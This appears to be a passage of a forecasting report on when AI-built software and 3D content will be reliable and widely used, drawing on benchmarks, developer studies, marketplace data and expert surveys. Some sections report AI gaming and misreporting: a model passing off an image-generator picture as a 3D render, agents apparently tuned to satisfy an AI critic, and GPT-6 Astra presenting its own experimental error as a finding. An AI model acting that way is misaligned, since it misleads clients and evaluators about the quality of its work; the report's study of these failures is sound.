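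The briefs are also more complete than most customers' orders. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief and the input files, and reviewers checked that nothing necessary was missing. Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelance work, which comes with less background than an office job. But a shop owner ordering software for the first time has no one to fill in what she forgot to mention.

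Three judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if at least two decide that its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but some work met the listed requirements and still fell short of professional standards.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, barely more than chance would produce. Nearly everything failed, and two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, long enough to notice an ugly house but probably not a flaw in how a program protects its users' data.

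Many of the first failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted, empty or unusable files, 36% were incomplete, 46% were of poor quality and 15% were inconsistent. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, and a web game worked but looked amateurish.

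### From six projects to 99

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, almost twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, later listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%.

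The next increase was much larger. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the comparisons Anthropic published with the model on 9 November. In the same comparisons, Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, which match Scale Labs' figures.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
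| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | −3.66 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | −3.14 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | −1.67 |
| Before 9 November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 | −1.31 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | −0.35 |

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can keep rising in a straight line while the percentage stays below 100.

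Early reports of the July result, such as the newsletter Import AI (2026), gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22. Its final score of 15.8% implies that it succeeded on about three of them.

The automation rate pools all 23 categories of work, so it can't be used to compare software with 3D. Separate rates for each category would be imprecise, because a category has only about ten projects on average. At a success rate of 41%, the standard error would be about 15 percentage points, and one good or bad release could reverse the order of software and 3D.

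The individual results still suggest where agents struggle. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval. Agents also wrote good code for interactive charts. They did badly on architecture, games and web development, where they had to use what they had made, notice its faults and fix them. These weaknesses affect both products in the reference questions.

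### A good picture of a bad model

Two of the projects the Center for AI Safety published in July show how far AI had come in 3D work. In one, a client wanted her engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, instead of the rectangular one. The job called for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and a jeweller would have had to redo them.

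The other client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it. The 3D model that the picture should have been rendered from was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it and found out later that nobody could work from the model.

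This kind of error also makes automated judging unreliable. The Center built an AI judge that was meant to open both deliverables in the right applications and inspect them as a client would. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until it agreed with the human judges about four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. They then tested it on two models they hadn't used to set the threshold.

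| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the new ones' success by a factor of two to three. The Center explains that judging such work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack, so a judge that can't operate a 3D editor will accept the bathroom picture.

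Another possible cause is that the newer agents had learned to satisfy an AI critic. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each deliverable like a demanding client, and the first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This process fixes the faults that an AI can detect. An AI judge that tends to miss the same faults as the critic would then find little wrong, but a person would still notice the faults that remained.

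For the software reference question, evaluators therefore have to compare an automated tester's verdicts with human ones again for each new generation of models, because agreement on last year's applications is not enough.

The Center also found that projects that took people longer were not harder for AI, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizons. Success stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and at testing a fast-moving game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecaster therefore can't assume that small 3D jobs will become reliable before large ones. A job's length may matter less than what the agent has to see and handle to complete it.

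### When the line reaches 90%

The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 12.4 months, which is slightly more than four doublings, or one about every three months. At that pace, it would reach 83% in February 2027 and an impossible 165% in May. Hinchcliffe also warns against extending the doubling pace of a score that has an upper limit.

The logit avoids this problem. It rose by 3.31 in the same 12.4 months, or about 0.267 a month. A score of 90% corresponds to a logit of 2.20, and 99% to 4.60. Starting from −0.35, the time to each is

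(2.20 + 0.35) / 0.267 ≈ 9.6 months

(4.60 + 0.35) / 0.267 ≈ 18.5 months

so the best system would reach 90% in late August 2027 and 99% in late May 2028.

The trend held up in one small test. A line through only the October 2025 and July 2026 scores would have predicted about 34% for November, and the actual score was 41%. Someone who updated the forecast when Opus 5.5 had 21% would have thought progress was falling behind, so single releases can mislead in both directions. Without the November score, the line reaches 90% around the start of November 2027, about two months later than with it.

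Chance also matters, because the first point rests on only six successes. If Manus had happened to complete three or four more projects, the rise since then would look noticeably slower. Allowing for chance at both ends of the line puts 90% about eight to 13 months after November 2026.

The test conditions also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a budget of $30 per project for its original set-up. By July the budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Brand and Burnham write that the first agents had one hour and little useful software, while the July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and the AI critic. Extra time alone probably did little, since Claude Opus 4.5 also had a much longer limit and better software than the first agents and still scored only 3.75%. The Center reports that the critic improved results but does not say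 by how much.

Suppose the better set-up doubled the odds of success and no further gains of this sort are possible. The models would then account for a rise of 2.62 instead of 3.31, and reaching 90% would take about 12 months. A vendor can also give its agents more time and money, so such gains are real as long as the customer is willing to pay for them. But they may not continue at the same rate, which is a problem for the forecast.

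If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average freelance price of $633. At a 41% success rate, the same budget would reduce that to about $364, which is a good price for a large job but more than the median job's price of $200. The client also has to check which results are acceptable, and someone has to redo the rejected jobs.

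The remaining projects are not a random selection of the original 240. An agent may fail on many of them for the same reason, such as an inability to follow moving images or operate a particular kind of program. If 5% of the projects were beyond any model for the next two years, models would have to score 94.7% on the others to reach 90% overall, which adds about two months. If more than 10% were, the overall score could not reach 90%. But a model that overcame one of these shared weaknesses could complete many more projects at once.

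It is also unclear how well a second human professional would do. If the AI's work were as good as the freelancers' on average and the judges found the two equal on 40% of projects, each side would win half of the remaining 60%, and the AI's automation rate would be 70%. Reaching 90% with the same share of ties would require the AI to win far more often than it lost. Similarly, on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks that Brand and Burnham also reviewed, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with human experts and tied 14%. It won more than twice as often as it lost, but its combined score was only 74%.

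Most of these corrections make the date later. August 2027 therefore looks like an early estimate for reaching 90% rather than a central one, though the pace has held up and a winter release could easily bring the date forward. Forecasters who relied on the AI judge would also have predicted too early a date, because its scores were ahead of the human judges' on this trend, by about three and a half months for Opus 4.8 and more than four months for GPT-5.5.

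The automation rate is also based on one deliverable per project, so repeated runs would be needed to show whether an agent would succeed on the same 99 projects every time.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has found much less work that it could hand over completely to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the organisation's own work and graded them as they would an employee. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools. Each model had one attempt and no human help, with its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have.

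Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the remaining requirements may be harder. The work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had handed it in.

In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to find the point, though the model had many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

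Again, none of the six models in Hong's November test met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch and the RLI use different standards, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. The RLI tests whether a client would accept one self-contained piece of work. Epoch expects an employee to know what the organisation needs, decide what is worth reporting and recognise when an experiment has gone wrong. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap, because an agent with a 41.3% chance of success on each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time.

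In February, Brand and Burnham expected this kind of gap. They wrote that even near-perfect scores on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, a third benchmark of professional tasks, would not mean that AI could replace whole jobs. Instead, people would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. The RLI is the closer comparison for the reference questions, because the shop owner is ordering an application and the studio is ordering a lamp, rather than hiring an employee.

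GDPval is less useful for forecasting the date, partly because many of its tasks are public. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, lists five models that scored between 79% and 86% on the original GDPval tasks but only 58% to 65% on Mercor's extended version. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the original tasks and the highest on the extended ones. The extended tasks may be harder, but the change in ranking suggests that some models had also become better at the public test than at the work it represents. This is less likely with the RLI because 230 of its 240 projects are private.

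Epoch's count of zero also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers drop tasks from a test once a model can do them, the results will keep showing failure even as their organisation hands over more of its work to AI.

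## What developers, studios and buyers do with the output

Test scores alone aren't enough to forecast when AI-generated software and 3D content will reach mainstream use. Programmers adopted AI quickly, even when it was slowing some of them down, but buyers of 3D models have spent very little on AI-generated ones.

### More code, few more releases

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of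 them to AI.

The order itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. He and colleagues estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. By this estimate, AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of that rise also came from AI, for example through automated reviewers. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

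The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This may partly be because people who already write more code have more occasions to use AI. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Reviewers couldn't keep up as the company's pull requests tripled, because the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that no human colleague reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Even so, the proportion of changes that reversed earlier ones did not increase.

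That is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but programmers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a hidden security flaw could go unnoticed for years. The 32% is the closest this company came to using AI code unchecked, but each change still had an author who could read code and colleagues who could undo it. A shop owner has neither, so this is still some way from the software reference question.

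Even twice as many pull requests may not lead to much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. They estimated that tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The increase was 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work by themselves. But according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, projects increased by 50% and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%.

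Interactive agents also had a smaller effect at each stage closer to release. According to IT Brew, they raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, fit it together with everyone else's changes and judge whether the result is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists normally use for such cases, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

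Y = [aC⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where Y is the number of releases, C is coding, H is the human work around it, and a is the weight of coding. All three quantities start at 1. As a rough illustration, suppose commits measure C. A 180% increase makes C = 2.8, and a weight of about 0.57 then reproduces the 30% rise in releases.

With that weight, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 32%. Raising C to 2.8 and doubling H would increase them by about 130%. A better coding model therefore helps very little until the human part speeds up. The company that He and colleagues studied automated review, which is one piece of the human part, and this helps explain how its pull requests could double. Pull requests also come earlier in the process than releases, so the two studies don't conflict.

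Demand is another limit. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total usage, so growth in new apps is poor evidence that people are relying on them. Limited demand matters less for the usage version of the software question, which asks about AI's share of new web applications. A shop owner who orders one from an AI product instead of a programmer raises that share even if the total stays the same.

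### From a slowdown to a speed-up

METR ran its first trial of whether AI makes programmers faster from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. With AI, they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

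METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones finished 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no change in speed, and METR considers both results unreliable because developers had started to avoid working without AI.

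Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that he expected to take AI two hours and him 20 hours. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold even a small share of their work from it. As an invented example, suppose they withheld tasks that made up 20% of their normal working time, and AI would have cut the time for those tasks by 60%. If AI cut the time for the other 80% by 4%, the total saving would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 15%, but the trial would measure only 4%. METR also thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured.

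By late 2025, some experienced programmers were turning down paid work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. These refusals are more useful for forecasting use than the speed estimates are.

METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, in results published in May 2026. Their median estimates of how much AI changed the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the effect is so large, and the developers in its first trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

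METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. The pilot randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which trains a model further. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

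The pilot measures the gain from one model to a later one, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. It also used a single task whose goal can be measured by timing, which suits AI well. He and colleagues studied ordinary work across a whole company and found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.6. Too few developers still worked without AI for a precise comparison, but a jump as large as the pilot's won't necessarily appear in a company where code has to wait for review.

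### Programmers use what they don't trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest regular survey of their habits. According to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The latest edition, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), had 30,903 responses from 169 countries. He et al. cite it as finding that over 70% of developers now use AI daily.

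Our World in Data cautions that the respondents are not a random sample and that the question about AI changed in 2026. The new wording covers AI agents as well as tools, and any use at work instead of only in software development. This broader wording could account for some of the apparent growth since 2025.

The share of developers who distrusted AI's accuracy, however, rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025). In the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users (Stack Overflow, 2026). Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

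Rising use and falling trust are consistent if programmers check the output, because even an unreliable tool can be worth using when checking takes little effort. The surveys of developers are therefore a poor guide to when buyers who can't program will rely on AI. METR's trials and the GitHub study did not include such buyers.

### Why few people buy generated 3D models

CGTrader is an online marketplace with more than two million 3D models for games, videos and 3D printing. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reports the company's figures for June 2025 to May 2026. One in six newly uploaded models was AI-generated, but AI-generated models brought in $1 of every $90 in revenue.

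If all the revenue had come from models uploaded that year, a human-made upload would have earned about 18 times as much as a generated one:

(89 ÷ 5) / (1 ÷ 1) ≈ 18

But CGTrader has been collecting models since 2011, and older ones, nearly all made by people, still sell. If those older models brought in half the revenue, the ratio for new uploads would fall to about nine. Generated models may also be cheaper, in which case they would make up a larger share of units sold than of revenue. The gap is large under any of these assumptions, though smaller than in the headline figures.

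Poor quality is the best-supported explanation. CGTrader's buyers named quality as their main criterion, ahead of price. In its survey, 20% of buyers had found AI-generated models not good enough, 7% had used them only with heavy editing and 5% thought they worked well. If those are the only buyers who had tried one, about one in six was satisfied. Among people who buy models for 3D printing, only 4% thought AI worked well. These buyers find out quickly whether a model is sound, because a bad one breaks or won't print.

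These answers cover many kinds of object and a year in which generators improved, so they aren't an estimate of the pass rate in the 3D reference question. But they do make a rate near 90% seem unlikely.

Some buyers may dislike the AI label because they object to how developers obtained the training data, or fear that their own customers will. Others may doubt that anyone can own the copyright in a generated chair, or worry that it copies an artist's work too closely. But hobbyists who print things at home were among the most critical buyers, and they have little reason to worry about lawsuits, which again suggests that buyers are concerned about quality.

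Customers may be making their own 3D assets instead of buying them, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. A studio with a good generator can make a chair in about a minute, so it has no reason to buy one made with a similar tool. If every generator became perfect, sales of generated props might fall to zero even as their use rose sharply. Marketplace revenue is therefore a bad measure of how much generated 3D content people use, and it becomes less accurate as generators improve.

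An experiment could separate the effect of quality on shoppers' choices from the effect of the label. Researchers would show shoppers generated and artist-made chairs, label the origin of half the chairs of each kind, and reveal the origin of any unlabeled chair before anyone paid. Suppose that 10% of shoppers chose a given artist-made chair, with or without a label, while 6% chose a generated chair without a label and 3% chose it with one. Quality would then account for four points of the seven-point gap between the labeled chairs, and the label for three.

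A marketplace could test whether legal doubts put buyers off by selling the same generated models with and without a promise to cover legal claims. If the promise mattered much more to companies than to hobbyists, legal doubts would be part of the problem. Finding out whether customers make their own props with generators would require records from the customers, such as how many generated files studios import into their projects. Sales figures for each type of model would also help. If customers had started to generate their own, sales of crates and lamps should fall well before sales of animated characters, which generators still make badly.

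CGTrader itself is pursuing a mix of AI and human work through a partnership with Tencent. In their workflow, designers use AI to refine a model's topology and textures, split it into parts and prepare it for production. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, calls this "AI-accelerated" work. Objects made this way may sell well without bringing the 3D reference question closer to resolution, because a person still repairs them.

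### Game studios and their players

GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), a survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, covers more than 2,300 people who work in games. In January 2026, 36% of them used generative AI for their job. The users could name several purposes:

| Purpose | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
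| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Making assets | 19% | 7% |
| Features that players use directly | 5% | 2% |

Assets include pictures and sounds, so fewer than 7% were making 3D objects with AI. The comparison with code is rough, since the survey also reached marketers, investors and others who make neither code nor assets. But artists and programmers each made up about a sixth of the respondents, so the mix of jobs doesn't explain why AI was used so much more for code.

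Opinion in the game industry is turning against AI. In GDC's surveys, the share of respondents who think AI is having a negative effect on the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Among visual and technical artists, the 2026 figure was 64%. GDC changed its questionnaire and outreach in 2026 and advises against most comparisons with earlier surveys, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

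Much of the opposition concerns the sources of training data, the energy that AI uses and the threat to jobs, which cleaner 3D meshes would not resolve. Among respondents, 28% had lost a job in the industry in the past two years. One audio director wrote that none of the studio's AI-generated work reaches players, and a solo developer who depends on AI tools still refused to put AI output into the game.

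Disapproval doesn't always stop people from using AI, however. An artist in Ukraine who said AI was theft felt obliged to use it to keep the job. Programmers' use of AI also rose while their trust in it fell. Senior managers, who have more say over how a studio works, used it more than junior staff (47% against 29%). One designer kept quiet about using it for fear of a backlash, so the survey may miss some use. The 52% is therefore a reason to expect delay in game art, but it doesn't prove that studios will avoid AI.

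Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games, asks developers to disclose AI-generated content that players will see. The number of games with a disclosure is a poor measure of how widely developers use generated props, because a game with one AI-generated picture counts the same as a game with a thousand generated crates, and developers who fear a backlash have a reason not to disclose. Sales of these games wouldn't show whether players mind AI-generated content either, because a developer with no money for artists probably has little for marketing, which would also reduce sales. A more useful disclosure would list the kind of asset and whether a person had repaired it.

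### The adoption lag

The adoption lag is the time between a tool becoming good enough and most potential users relying on it. For programmers who check their own code, this lag was close to zero or negative. Most were already using AI in 2025, when METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

The threshold in the usage questions is a quarter of new web applications or new props, which is lower than "most". If the share is 5% when the software becomes reliable enough, the surveys and the company study provide a slow and a fast pace for its growth to 25%.

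From 2023 to 2025, the logit of the share of developers using AI rose by about 0.78 a year. At that pace, going from 5% to 25%, a rise of 1.85 in the logit, would take 28 months. At the company with the doubling target, AI's share of pull requests went from near zero to about 90% in ten months. If "near zero" means 5%, the logit rose by about 0.51 a month, and going from 5% to 25% would take under four months. The company's pace is probably exaggerated, since it may not have labelled all of its early AI work.

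The questions also cover all orders from the preceding 12 months, which adds a further delay. Even if every buyer switched on the same day, AI's share of the past year's orders would take three months to reach a quarter. Including this delay, the lag is about eight months at the fast pace and about 34 months at the slow one.

Small firms ordering web applications will probably fall between the two. Trying an AI product costs a shop owner little, and her customers neither see the code nor care who wrote it. But the company in the study had unlimited tools, staff who practised every day and a boss who demanded results, while a shop owner may order one application in five years. She also can't easily tell that the product has become reliable, so someone she trusts has to tell her, such as a tester, an insurer or another shop owner.

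He and his colleagues compare what they saw with firms' computer purchases between the 1970s and 1990s, which paid off only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Small shops have less to reorganise than large firms. In February 2026, METR cited a statistic that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, which suggests that the average project was far behind the leaders in using such tools.

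For props, the slow pace of 34 months is a better starting point, and the real lag could be longer. Players see the art, so a studio risks its reputation with generated props in a way it doesn't with generated code. A big game can take years to make, and changing the way artists work halfway through is expensive. The people who would have to approve the props are also the ones most opposed to them. Small studios without artists could adopt generated props much sooner, and a single crate is easy to try and replace. How soon the share reaches a quarter may depend on whether large studios, which need the most props, follow them.

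## What experts and forecasters expect

Trend lines can't account for everything that might speed up or slow down AI progress, so researchers also ask experts when they expect AI to reach particular milestones. Researchers have asked large expert panels about software milestones that are either much easier or much harder to reach than the one in the software reference question, and have asked them hardly anything about 3D content.

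### What AI researchers predicted in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers predicted when AI would reach a long list of milestones. All of them had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team emailed about 18,500 people, offered most of them $50, and got answers from 15%. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when AI would outperform people at everything, so people especially interested in such forecasts probably didn't dominate the survey.

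The survey covered 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded AI labs could within a year build a system to do it, whether or not the lab wanted to. Each researcher answered questions about four tasks, which gave roughly 250 estimates per task.

One task, close to the software reference question, was to build a website that takes payments, including the server side and a secure payment connection, from a set of specifications without further human help. The combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do this by 2028. It gave the same chance that AI could fine-tune an existing language model, or train it further, after a one-sentence instruction. Both milestones arrived early. By early 2026, code agents could build working web applications from a description at least some of the time.

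AI has already reached the milestone in the researchers' survey, but this is weak evidence about the reference question, because the survey asked about capability and set no success rate. By a rough estimate, today's leading models deliver a complete and secure application for about 28% of orders when the vendor builds in security instructions, which is far below the 90% threshold.

One of the 39 tasks involved 3D. The AI would watch a short video of a place, such as a walk through a house, and build a 3D model good enough to make a realistic video from a very different angle. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the typical forecast for this task moved about 1.9 years earlier (interval 0.15 to 3.65) among respondents who answered with years. A cloud of Gaussian splats would be enough, and none of the 39 tasks involved making a production-ready asset or a game.

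The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and consistently forecast later arrival. For AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 when they gave probabilities. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

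Fixed dates are especially awkward for milestones only a few years away. People who gave probabilities for the payment site gave none for dates before 2033, so their 2028 forecast comes from a curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers. If someone gives an 80% chance within ten years and 96% within 20, a curve of the type the team used reaches 50% after about 4.3 years. If the 20-year answer is 98% instead, the curve takes about 5.4 years, so a difference of two percentage points in a guess about 2043 moves that person's date for the payment site by more than a year.

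### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part that summer: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also included 58 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public.

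Experts disagree widely and are unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. The range of plausible dates would therefore still be wide even if the experts agreed with each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May, contains the panel's questions most closely related to software. The panel predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time, as measured by METR, on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

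Panelists also predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours. On 8 May 2026, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's median and close to the other two.

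The best models may also have reached the eight-hour milestone. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 19% of that. If the week-long tasks that Faisal reported in November mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio still holds, the best models' 80% horizon is just under eight hours.

The experts' median forecasts are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 at the end of the year means a doubling about every 216 days. At that pace, the figure would reach eight hours in September 2027. For it to take until 2030, the experts' median date, the pace would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown. But people may also answer more cautiously when asked for a year than when asked for a number of hours, in which case the 2030 median partly reflects the question's wording.

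LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) sets a much higher bar. The AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the 50% date to about 2057. Because this AGI would have to do the work of many other occupations besides programming and 3D art, the 2057 date doesn't indicate when AI-generated software or 3D content will be reliable enough for mainstream use.

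Press coverage made one LEAP result look more precise than it was. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress in which, among other things, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would pick that scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would pick it, the average answer would be 23%, even though none of them would expect most of the panel to pick it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

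Later surveys moved away from software. The ninth covered major risks. The tenth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits.

### When an AI company could do without its programmers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder. At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

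The group had based its dates on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and it is the group's preferred measure. A simple version of the model assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

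U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

U₀ is the uplift today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

All three inputs are uncertain, and changing any one of them moves the date by several months or more.

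| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The fourfold uplift is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, and 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's second trial. Both are probably biased. Lifland and colleagues suspect that the employees overestimate the effect, while METR thinks its trial understated it. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. A constant exaggeration matters less for the doubling time, because it affects early and late surveys alike.

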